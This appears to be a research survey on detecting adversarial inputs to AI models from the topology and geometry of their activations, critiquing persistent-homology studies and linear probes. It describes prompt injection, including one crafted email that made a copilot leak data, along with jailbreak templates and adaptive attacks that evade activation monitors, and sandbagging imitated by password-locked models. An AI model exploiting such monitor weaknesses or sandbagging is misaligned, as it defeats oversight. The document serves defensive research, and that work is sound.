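# Topological and geometric signatures of adversarial inputs in model activations

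## Activations, adversarial inputs and how detection is scored

An adversarial input is one built to make a machine-learning model misbehave. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training, or a web page with hidden commands for an AI agent. Such inputs change a neural network's internal values as well as its output. Topological and geometric detectors look for that change in the shape of the internal values. They measure how many separate clusters and loops the values form, how many directions they vary in, how sharply they curve, and how far they lie from the values that ordinary inputs produce. The main alternative is a linear classifier on the same values, which takes almost no compute to run.

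### From an input to its activations

A neural network works through its layers in order. In the simplest design, which Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, take as their standard case, layer l computes

h_l = φ(W_l · h_{l−1} + b_l)

Here h_{l−1} is the vector of numbers from the previous layer, W_l and b_l are a matrix and a vector learned in training, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry. The vector h_l is the activation at layer l. An image classifier starts from pixel values, 150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and ends with one number per class. The label is the class with the largest number. The values in the middle layers usually form a grid with a height, a width and a number of channels, but the grid can be flattened into one vector, so each image gives one activation per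 layer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector for each token at each layer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied prompts of 1,024 tokens in models with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, so each prompt produced 32,768 activation vectors.

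Many studies keep only the last token's activation. In these models, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this reason for its choice. Using only the last token is also convenient because a prompt of any length then yields one vector per layer, as an image does.

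Classifiers that read only the last token can miss jailbreaks. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained small classifiers on the last token of plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models. The classifiers caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all of them the same classifier fired at the request's own tokens, so the evidence was present earlier but had faded by the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless prompt in the comparison set.

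### What there is to detect

To make an adversarial image, an attacker takes an image x with correct label c\* and looks for a perturbation δ, with size below a small bound ε, that makes the network assign x + δ to a class other than c\*. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a common setting in which no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference people usually cannot see.

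Attacks on language models have no such bound. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its training should make it refuse, often by wrapping the request in role play or obfuscation. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a case in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything.

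To plant a backdoor trigger, an attacker trains the model to behave in a special way when a secret phrase appears. Fay and colleagues built a variant by fine-tuning two models to underperform on a set of questions unless the prompt contained a password. They compared the locked and unlocked states of the same model, so the comparison involves no hostile text from outside.

Text attacks have no bound on how much they change the input. An injected instruction makes the input longer and changes its topic and formatting, and any of these changes can move an activation. A detector that separates attacked from clean prompts may therefore be responding to differences in length, topic or formatting.

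### The manifold hypothesis

The main reason to expect a geometric trace comes from work on images. A manifold is a smooth surface of any number of dimensions, and the manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) states the hypothesis formally and provides a test for it. Most settings of an image's 150,528 pixel values look like static, and photographs are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have an intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which data vary) of only 26 to 43.

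One conjecture is that adversarial inputs leave this surface. Training shows the network points near the surface and leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained, so a step off the surface should be the easiest way to fool it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on synthetic letters that they generated from known fonts and transformations, so they knew the surface exactly. For each adversarial image, they searched for the nearest point on the surface. That point was almost always the original image, and the distance to it almost equalled the size of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the surface nearly at a right angle.

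The same authors also found adversarial images that stay on the surface. Instead of perturbing a letter's pixels, they perturbed the hidden parameters that generate it, and the classifier still made mistakes. Such images took more effort to find, but *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. So although ordinary attacks leave the surface, an attacker may be able to stay on it. Salvatore and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't require adversarial images to leave the surface. The region of image space that a standard network confidently assigns to one class has over 130,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of that class, so nearly every image lies close to every class's region. *When adversarial examples are excusable*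 (2022) finds no real consensus on the cause and reports that defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record.

The conjecture concerns pixels, while the detectors measure activations, and a network may either shrink or enlarge an anomaly as it passes through the layers. It is also unclear whether the conjecture carries over to text. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that four language models use to represent tokens, before any context enters, lie on a smooth surface. All four models failed the test because the local dimension varies too much from token to token. This is little direct evidence about deeper layers, but it is a reason not to assume a smooth surface there.

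### Linear probes

A linear probe ignores shape. It takes an activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, both fitted to examples with labels such as "clean" and "adversarial". Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space and the score measures how far h lies along it. A threshold turns the score into a decision. Many papers first pass the score through a sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1, as *NeuroBreak* (2025) does for harmful prompts; its probes reached 76% accuracy in shallow layers and 93% in later ones.

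The method adds very little computation because the model has already computed h. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. A geometric detector has to offer something the probe lacks to justify its extra computation and complexity.

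### Three objects under one name

Papers in this field use "latent space" for three different things, and results about one need not hold for another.

An activation cloud contains one activation from each of many inputs, all at the same layer. Fay and colleagues use clouds of 4,096 last-token activations. A token cloud, which Viswanathan and colleagues measure, contains the activations of all the tokens in one prompt at one layer. A weighted graph describes one forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input. Its vertices are the network's neurons, its edges are the connections between them, and its weights depend on the input.

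The same disturbance can have opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the peak intrinsic dimension of its token cloud, while shuffling the text behind an activation cloud lowered the peak. Typical values also differ, at around 10 for token clouds and 40 for activation clouds. A claim that some disturbance "raises the dimension of the latent space" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which cloud it refers to.

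The choice of object also determines what kind of detector is possible. Token clouds and weighted graphs come from one input, so they suit single-input detectors, which score each input. The overall shape of an activation cloud is a property of a group of inputs, so it suits batch-level detectors, which give one result for the whole group without identifying which inputs are adversarial.

Fay and colleagues' main experiment is batch-level in this sense. At each layer, they drew 64 clouds of clean activations and 64 of adversarial ones, summarised each cloud with persistent homology (a method that records the distance scales at which components and loops appear and disappear), and trained a classifier on the summaries. The classifier separated the clean clouds from the adversarial ones perfectly. Each example it labelled was a group of 4,096 inputs, either all clean or all adversarial.

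Averaging alone can make it easy to tell a batch of adversarial inputs from a batch of clean ones. Suppose some measurement is higher for adversarial inputs by a tenth of its standard deviation. On a single input, the best threshold is right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The mean of 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, and a threshold on the mean is right more than 99.9% of the time. A method can therefore separate batches perfectly and still be nearly useless for detecting individual inputs. Real traffic also mixes clean and adversarial inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a batch of 4,096 contains 0.4 attacks on average, and comparing pure batches does not show that so few attacks would noticeably change the batch's shape.

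### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector labels correctly. It depends on the mix of clean and adversarial inputs in the test. That mix is usually half and half, which is very different from the mix in real use.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the proportion of adversarial inputs or on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. However, it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones. If 1% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.99, yet no threshold with a false positive rate under 1% catches any attack.

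Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what an operator needs. Recall is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The evaluator sets the detector's threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, then measures recall at that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compare their classifiers this way, at a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary chat traffic.

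The false positive rate has to be so low because attacks are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 99 of the attacks and flag 9,999 harmless inputs, which is about 100 false alarms for each attack caught. Its accuracy would be 99%, lower than the 99.99% of a detector that never flags anything.

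The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.01% to give one false alarm per attack caught. Small test sets cannot establish a rate that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless inputs could still have an actual rate of 0.3%, which here means 30 false alarms per attack caught. If 1 in 100 inputs were an attack, as Kale and Vishwanath assume for their cost estimates, a false positive rate of about 1% would give one false alarm per attack caught. They note that this attack frequency is above current estimates for web pages and close to the figure for resumes.

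The choice of harmless inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. Kale and Vishwanath trained injection probes in the usual way on six models and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on the usual test. They then ran the probes on the same points in the same conversations with the injection removed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases in applications that the training data covered. Seven simple counts, such as the length of the prompt and the number of messages so far, reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the usual test in those applications without access to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

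### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

All these measures are computed on a given set of attacks. A fixed attack, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts, is made without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and chooses inputs to evade it, for instance by searching for a prompt that produces the harmful answer but whose activations score as harmless.

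*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on a middle layer that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptively attacked ones. The highest score among the 300 was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped. Because the plain prompts carried no attack, some of the drop might also appear with fixed attacks. Doda's ready-made templates lowered detection by 8 to 31 percentage points, though never to zero.

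Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the detector. Fay and colleagues report that their topological signature persists on a collection of injected emails written to evade TaskTracker, an earlier detector that also uses activations. Those attacks were adaptive against TaskTracker but not against persistent homology, since nobody had written them to change the shape of an activation cloud.

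## Persistent homology of activations from many inputs

The topological signature that Fay and colleagues report is a set of differences between barcodes. A barcode depends only on the distances between points, so four points are enough to show how the method works.

### From distances to a barcode

Fay and colleagues use the Vietoris–Rips construction. For a chosen distance ε, it draws an edge between any two points at most ε apart. It fills in a triangle wherever three points are all connected to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger sets of points. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε. Increasing ε adds edges and triangles and never removes any, so the complexes form a growing family, the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

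Persistent homology tracks components and loops through this family. A component is a group of points connected by edges, directly or through other points. At ε = 0 every point is its own component, and each edge that links two components merges them. A loop is a closed chain of edges around a hole. It appears when an edge closes the chain and disappears when triangles cover the hole. Each component gives a 0-bar and each loop a 1-bar, running from the scale where the feature appears (its birth) to the scale where it disappears (its death).

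For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, there are no edges and four components below ε = 1. At ε = 1 all four sides appear, so three 0-bars end. The fourth never ends, because one component always remains, and barcode statistics exclude it. The four sides also enclose a hole, so a 1-bar starts at 1. At ε = √2 (about 1.41) the diagonals appear, so every three corners form a triangle. The triangles fill the hole, and the 1-bar ends. The finite part of the barcode is therefore three 0-bars from 0 to 1 and one 1-bar from 1 to √2.

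### Component bars measure spread

The finite 0-bars die at the edge lengths of the cloud's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of edges that connects all its points. The tree can be built by going through the pairs of points from nearest to farthest and keeping an edge whenever it joins two separate groups, which is exactly when a 0-bar ends. Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* to study 0-bars without building the filtration.

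A tree on n points has n − 1 edges, so the mean 0-bar death is the length of the tree divided by n − 1. It is 1 for the square and becomes 2 if we double the square's sides. The mean 0-bar death therefore measures one kind of spread, the distance between neighbouring points.

Multiplying every distance in a cloud by a factor c also multiplies every birth, death and bar length by c, but doesn't change the number of bars or the ratio of birth to death. A larger cloud of the same shape therefore has 1-bars that start later and last longer.

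### What the stability theorem protects

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved the stability theorem in 2007, and Fay and colleagues cite it as proof that persistent homology is robust to noise. If every point moves by at most δ, every distance between two points changes by at most 2δ. We can then pair the bars of the old Vietoris–Rips barcode with those of the new one so that no endpoint moves by more than 2δ. Only bars of length 4δ or less can be left unpaired.

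It follows that the mean 0-bar death also changes by at most 2δ. The number of 1-bars is not stable in this way, because tiny movements can create or remove short bars. For example, a rhombus whose sides and short diagonal all have length 1 has no 1-bar, because those five edges appear together at ε = 1 and two triangles fill the shape. Stretching the short diagonal to 1.001 creates a 1-bar from 1 to 1.001. A count of 1-bars gives this bar the same weight as the bar of the square, which is about 400 times as long.

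The theorem also assumes that every point moves only a little, so it gives no useful bound when an attacker replaces one input with another whose activation is far from the original's.

### Clean and poisoned prompts in six models

Fay and colleagues took their main data from TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*. Each input combines a user's request with a retrieved passage. In a poisoned input, the passage also contains an injected task, such as a coding exercise or a harmful question. The test set has 31,134 each of clean and poisoned inputs. The six models are Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and Llama 3 70B.

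At each of five layers per model, they drew the 64 clean and 64 poisoned samples of 4,096 last-token activations described earlier and computed a barcode for each. They reduced every barcode to 41 numbers. Thirty-five of these come from five quantities: the deaths of 0-bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of 1-bars. For each quantity they recorded the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, median and two quartiles. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their persistent entropy, for 0-bars and 1-bars separately. Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars:

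E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the length of bar i divided by the total length

It is highest when all bars have the same length.

Many of the 41 numbers are correlated, so Fay and colleagues dropped those that correlated above 0.5 with one they had kept. This left between four and nine for Mistral, depending on the layer. A logistic regression trained on the remaining numbers from 70% of the samples correctly classified all of the other 30%, in every model and at every layer. In Mistral's later layers, 30 samples per class, each with 100 activations, were enough for perfect classification.

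The features that mattered most were the mean 0-bar death and the number of 1-bars. Poisoned clouds have a higher mean 0-bar death than clean ones and fewer 1-bars, which last longer on average. Fay and colleagues call this combination topological compression. The 1-bars in poisoned clouds also tend to start later, and their entropy is usually lower, so a few long bars account for more of the total length. "Compression" refers to the smaller number of loops, although the poisoned cloud is more spread out than the clean one.

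The rise in mean 0-bar death holds for all six models. The other two parts have exceptions:

- In Phi-3-mini, poisoned clouds have fewer 1-bars up to layer 24 but more at layer 32, by about 136 on average.
- In Llama 3 70B, the difference in the number of 1-bars changes direction from layer to layer with no clear trend.
- In Mixtral, 1-bars last longer in poisoned clouds up to layer 24 but not at layer 32.

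The size of the difference also varies with the layer, and the pattern differs between models. In Mistral, a poisoned cloud has about four fewer 1-bars than a clean one at layer 1 and about 155 fewer at layer 16. In Llama 3 8B, it has about 87 fewer at layer 1 and about 18 fewer at layer 16.

Barcodes take a lot of computation. A sample of 4,096 points has 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion possible triangles. Each barcode took about 37 seconds and 2 GB of memory on an A100, a data-centre GPU. One model took about 50 minutes on four of these GPUs, and all six models took about five hours. That is fast enough for research or a nightly check of stored traffic, but too slow for screening prompts as they arrive. Linear classifiers on single activations were also nearly as accurate on the same data in most layers.

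### Password-locked models

Fay and colleagues claim that the same signature appears in their password-locked versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without the password, these models imitate sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

Logistic regression again separated the locked and unlocked states perfectly. In Llama, the 1-bars also broadly follow the signature if we treat the locked state as the adversarial one. In the locked state, they start later at all five layers, there are 3 to 135 fewer of them, and they last longer at every layer except 16.

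Mistral is different. The table gives the average change in its 1-bars from clean to poisoned prompts and from the unlocked to the locked state.

| Mistral layer | Mean birth, poisoned minus clean | Number of 1-bars, poisoned minus clean | Mean birth, locked minus unlocked | Number of 1-bars, locked minus unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | −4 | +0.005 | −27 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −119 | +0.19 | −14 |
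| 16 | +0.24 | −155 | −0.04 | −11 |
| 24 | +0.57 | −154 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | +14.7 | −166 | −14.6 | −9 |

From layer 16 onwards, injection and locking shift the births in opposite directions. At layer 32 the shifts are almost equal in size, +14.7 for injection and −14.6 for locking. The lengths of the 1-bars also shift in opposite directions at layers 24 and 32. Treating the unlocked state as the adversarial one would make the birth shifts agree in direction in the deeper layers, but they would then disagree in the early layers, and the shifts in the number of 1-bars would disagree almost everywhere.

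The perfect accuracy does not establish a common signature, because Fay and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each model, layer and comparison, and each could learn whichever direction worked. A stronger test would train a classifier on injected prompts and apply it unchanged to the password-locked model. Given the published differences, such a classifier would probably fail in Mistral's last layer if it relied on when 1-bars start.

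Both attacks tend to reduce the number of 1-bars in the adversarial state, but this shared effect is weaker. In the locking experiment it appears at nine of the ten combinations of model and layer, although in Mistral the difference is much smaller than for injection from layer 8 onwards. The stability theorem also does not guarantee that the number of 1-bars stays stable under small changes to the data.

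The locking experiment also used less data. Its whole question set has 3,347 items, fewer than the 4,096 activations in one sample of the main experiment, so its samples must have been smaller or contained repeated activations.

### What else could separate the clouds

The clean and poisoned activations in TaskTracker clearly differ, but the injected instructions may not cause the difference, and detecting it may not require topology.

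One problem is that the samples overlap. Sixty-four samples of 4,096 make 262,144 draws from a pool of 31,134 activations, so each activation appears in about eight samples. If the samples are independent random draws from the full pool, any two of the same class share about 540 activations. About 45 samples per class are used for training, and about 99.8% of the activations in a test sample also appear in at least one of them. The test therefore measures whether the classifier recognises new samples from the same two pools, not how it would do on prompts from elsewhere.

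Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) warn about the same issue in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. Their paper, which shares an author with Fay and colleagues' paper, follows activation clouds during fine-tuning using a 41-number summary modelled on the one in that earlier work. They also drew 64 overlapping samples per cloud, but averaged them into one observation because treating them as independent greatly exaggerated statistical significance. By that standard, Fay and colleagues' main experiment compares one clean pool with one poisoned pool at each layer, and any consistent difference between the pools could produce perfect accuracy.

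The pools differ in ways unrelated to attacks. According to the appendix of Abdelnabi and colleagues, the clean test passages come from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples typically contain several paragraphs, while most injected tasks went into passages from another dataset, SQuAD. This design was sensible for their own detector. They trained it on pairs of clean and poisoned inputs that shared a SQuAD passage, so it could not learn to use the source as a shortcut, and the unfamiliar clean passages made the test harder. But a classifier trained on the test set itself can use the source dataset to tell the pools apart. The 418,110 matched pairs in TaskTracker's training set would allow a much better controlled topological comparison.

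The injected tasks could also spread the cloud simply by adding variety. In TaskTracker's standard set-up, the prompt includes an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out. The last token comes just before that list would begin, so its activation should reflect which tasks the prompt contains. A poisoned prompt contains the user's one or two tasks, as a clean prompt does, plus another that may be a programming exercise, a harmful question or a jailbreak. More varied tasks would probably give more varied activations, and so longer tree edges, even if the user had asked for all of them. Adding equally varied but legitimate requests to the clean prompts would test this explanation.

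The password experiment largely avoids both problems, because the locked and unlocked prompts contain the same questions and differ in the password. The signature is also least consistent in this experiment. This makes it more plausible that the source and variety of the text explain the injection result, though Mistral's fine-tuning may also have changed its activations in an unusual way.

### Would simpler statistics do as well?

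The mean 0-bar death measures spread, so its natural baselines are ordinary measures of spread that need no filtration, such as total variance or the mean distance between two points. If the poisoned cloud were just a larger copy of the clean one, it would show two of the three parts of topological compression, longer tree edges and longer-lasting 1-bars, but not the third, a fall in the number of 1-bars.

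One result from Fay and colleagues suggests a simpler measure. For each input, they took the difference between its activation and a baseline activation, then computed the mean cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between pairs of these difference vectors. The distance was usually larger for poisoned inputs in deeper layers, but noticeably smaller in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B. The barcodes were computed from a different set of vectors, so this result does not establish that they are redundant. A direct test would train the same classifier on total variance and mean pairwise distance for the same 128 samples.

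Malhotra and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, but on fine-tuning rather than attacks. They measured how fast each statistic changed from one training checkpoint to the next. Total variance, mean pairwise distance, the movement of the cloud's centre and the 1-bars all showed an early burst of change. The three simple statistics then returned to baseline, while the 1-bars kept changing. They conclude that persistent homology captures something the simple statistics do not. That may be right, but their measure adds up small shifts across many 1-bars, so some of the measured change could be noise in short bars.

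Short 1-bars are common even in clouds with no interesting shape. Malhotra and colleagues drew random points from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, matching the number of points and the dimension of their samples. The cloud had about 238 1-bars. Its 0-bar entropy was about 5.07, close to what they measured in fine-tuned models. This entropy is essentially the maximum for 160 points, since 159 bars of equal length have an entropy of ln 159 ≈ 5.07. In high dimensions, random points tend to be about equally far from their nearest neighbours, so their tree edges have nearly equal lengths.

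Fewer 1-bars therefore need not mean that the model has lost meaningful circular structure. The drop could come from a change in how many directions the cloud varies in, or in how evenly the variance is spread across them. To check, one could generate a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as each real cloud and compare the barcodes. If the two Gaussian clouds differed in the same way as the clean and poisoned clouds, the covariance would be enough to explain the difference.

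The direction of change is not specific to attacks either. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. 0-bar entropy fell in the three models that had no earlier instruction training, which they also call compression, but rose in Phi-3-mini, which already had such training. A monitor that treats compression as a sign of attack would have to distinguish compression caused by an attack from compression caused by an ordinary model update.

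### One adversarial input among 4,096

Even if attacks cause the signature, it describes a cloud of only adversarial inputs. A simple calculation shows what happens when only one input is adversarial.

Suppose the tree edges of a clean cloud of 4,096 activations have mean length m. Suppose an adversarial activation then replaces one clean activation and lies so far out that its tree edge has length 10m, while the other 4,094 edges don't change. The tree's total length rises from 4,095m to 4,104m, so the mean 0-bar death rises by 9/4,095, or about 0.2%.

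Ordinary variation between samples can easily hide a change of that size. If edge lengths have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, and we treat them as independent, the mean of 4,095 edges varies by about 0.3% from one clean sample to the next. An edge ten times the average is also a generous assumption, especially for an attacker trying to look normal.

The maximum 0-bar death, also among the 41 statistics, would reveal such an outlier much better. But this maximum is then just the distance from the outlier to its nearest neighbour. Computing that distance directly for every input is easier and also lets the operator see which input to block.

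### Neighbourhoods and neurons

Two other analyses by Fay and colleagues produce a value for each input, which makes them less vulnerable to dilution in principle.

The local dispersion ratio describes the neighbourhood of one input. It uses the difference between the last-token activation after the model has read the passage and the one before. For each difference vector, Fay and colleagues found its 30 nearest neighbours and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these neighbours vary most. If λ₁ is the variance along the main direction and λ₂, λ₃ and so on are the variances along the others, then

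local dispersion ratio = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. If the neighbours vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 9. If they lie almost on a line, it is close to 0.

In early layers, the ratio was higher for clean inputs. Around layer 16, it was often higher for poisoned ones, particularly when the model carried out the injected task or ignored it. When the model refused the task, the ratio usually fell below the clean level. So in the middle layers, where the barcodes indicate compression, successful injections vary in more local directions than clean inputs. The two findings are compatible because they come from different vectors and scales, but they make it harder to describe adversarial influence as a general simplification.

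Fay and colleagues may overstate the size of the effect. They chose 30 neighbours because, of the sizes they tried, it gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs. They also report a puzzling control, in which they split a mixed pool of clean and poisoned inputs at random into two balanced halves and found systematic differences between the halves. They take this as evidence that the ratio captures real geometry, but random halves of the same pool should not differ systematically, so the result may instead point to a problem with the control.

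The neuron-level analysis builds a point cloud from a single input. Each neuron becomes a point in the plane whose coordinates are its values at two layers. For Mistral, this gives 4,096 points per pair of layers. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so most points lie near the diagonal. Neurons whose values change a lot lie away from it and can form loops. The total length of the 1-bars measures how complex the change between the layers is.

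Fay and colleagues compared averages over 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs. In Mistral, clean inputs had the higher total in early layers and poisoned inputs had the higher total from about layer 12, which they call a phase transition. Llama 3 8B had a similar crossover at around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3-mini, clean inputs had the higher total throughout. The difference disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons, which supports their view that it depends on how particular neurons change between layers. It also faded when the two layers were ten apart.

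They also propose finding the most informative layers without labels by looking for layers where the total 1-bar length varies most across all inputs. The rank correlation between this variance and the gap between clean and poisoned inputs was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.93 in Llama and 0.50 in Phi-3-mini. Part of this correlation is automatic, because with equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs whose means differ by Δ, the gap adds Δ²/4 to the overall variance. In real traffic with few attacks, the gap would add almost nothing, so the method might select other layers.

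Because each input has its own barcode here, the method could be adapted to classify single inputs, like methods that compute barcodes from a model's attention maps. Its error rate would depend on how much individual clean and poisoned inputs overlap, which the averages over 1,000 inputs do not show.

### Image and text embeddings

Vu and colleagues apply persistent homology to CLIP and BLIP, two families of models that place images and text in a shared space. These models classify an image by finding the label whose text vector best matches the image's vector. An attacker perturbs the image so that a different label matches best.

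The method compares the barcode of a cloud X of image vectors with that of a cloud Y of text vectors. For bars of dimension i, the total persistence is the sum of bar lengths, each raised to a power α:

Persᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α

where b and d are a bar's birth and death. The total-persistence loss adds up the differences between the two clouds over all dimensions:

L(X, Y) = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(X) − Persᵢ(Y)|

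A second quantity, the multi-scale kernel loss, compares bars individually. With each bar as a point p = (b, d), and q̄ as the mirror image of q with its birth and death swapped, Vu and colleagues sum

(1 / 8πσ) · Σ [exp(−|p − q|² / 8σ) − exp(−|p − q̄|² / 8σ)]

over all pairs of bars p from X and q from Y, and then over dimensions. The number σ sets the scale at which two bars count as similar. Despite the name "loss", this quantity increases when the barcodes have similar bars, and longer bars also tend to increase it. A rise therefore has no fixed meaning.

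To see how attacks affect these losses, the authors generated adversarial versions of images from standard datasets and kept those that changed the predicted label. They then replaced a growing share of the clean images in a batch with them. With a perturbation limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, the total-persistence loss rose steadily in 58 of 65 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Most of the exceptions involved the simplest attack. The kernel loss was less consistent across datasets. It fell in all 25 combinations involving CLIP and ImageNet but rose in most of the others.

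The paper attributes the rise in total persistence to scattering. An attack must change the best-matching label, but it need not move the image into the tight cluster of ordinary images with that label. In the paper's simulations, looser clusters of points had longer minimum spanning trees. The same kind of spread dominates the language-model result.

The total-persistence loss may also be a poor measure of how well images and text match. The text cloud stays fixed as adversarial images enter the batch, so every change in the loss comes from the image cloud. The loss also ignores which image belongs to which text. *Topology-Aware Representation Alignment for Semi-Supervised Vision-Language Learning* (2026) measures the match more directly by counting the tree edges that link the same pairs in both clouds. Only 22% of edges matched for the original CLIP on clean batches of 128 image–text pairs,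 so the two clouds can connect their points very differently even without an attack.

For detection, Vu and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image's vector, which describes how moving that vector would change the loss. If α = 1 and we consider only 0-bars, the gradient depends on the directions from the image to its neighbours in the tree. The cloud includes 1,000 clean images for the smaller image collections and 3,000 for ImageNet.

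The gradients then enter a maximum mean discrepancy test, which asks whether two sets come from the same distribution. The test uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two images are similar. It takes the average of k within each set, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average of k between the sets. A large result is evidence that the sets differ. The new kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · τ(x, y) + ε₀] · ν(x, y)

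where ν measures how similar the two image vectors are, τ measures how similar their gradients are, and ε₀ is a small constant.

This detector works on batches, comparing a set of clean images with a set of adversarial ones in each test. Each set has 50 images for the smaller datasets and 100 for ImageNet. Plots of gradients for individual images show visible differences between clean and adversarial ones, but the paper measures detection only on sets.

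The experiments measure test power, the share of adversarial sets that the test correctly flags, with the false alarm rate on clean sets held at 5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the existing test SAMMD already came close to 100% for many attacks, leaving little room for improvement. Adding the total-persistence gradients helped more on ImageNet. Against a standard attack with a perturbation limit of 1, power rose by 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points for two CLIP models and by 1.5 and 16.7 points for two BLIP models. With a limit of 4, it rose by 14.3 and 8.2 points for the CLIP models, while both tests reached 100% for the BLIP models. The version with the kernel loss performed about as well as existing tests.

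These gains may not all come from topology, because the new kernel also drops SAMMD's comparison of the input images and uses only the models' vectors. Running the new test with ν alone would separate the two effects. A further comparison could replace the gradients with each image's distance to its nearest clean neighbours.

A 5% false alarm rate would also be a problem in practice. A service that checked a million harmless images a day in sets of 100 would run 10,000 tests and get about 500 false alarms, none of which would show which of the 100 images to inspect.

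## Topology measured on a single input

To tell whether an input is adversarial, a topological detector needs a structure it can compute from that input alone. A forward pass provides two. One is the graph of the network's connections, each weighted by the signal the input sends through it. The other, in a language model, is the attention map, a table of how much each token attends to every other token.

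### From a forward pass to a tree

Researchers call the weighted graph of a forward pass an activation graph. The edge from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer has weight

|W(i, j) · x(i)|

where x(i) is the activation of neuron i and W(i, j) is the weight that training gave the connection. Taking the absolute value means that a strong suppressing signal counts as much as a strong exciting one.

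The filtration adds edges in order of decreasing weight. In the version that *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) uses, every neuron starts as its own component. As with a point cloud, the edges that end 0-bars form a spanning tree, but here it is the maximum spanning tree, which has the largest total weight. The method ignores loops, so the barcode consists only of the weights of the tree's edges.

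Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| Connection | W | Edge weight for input (2, 1) | Edge weight for input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
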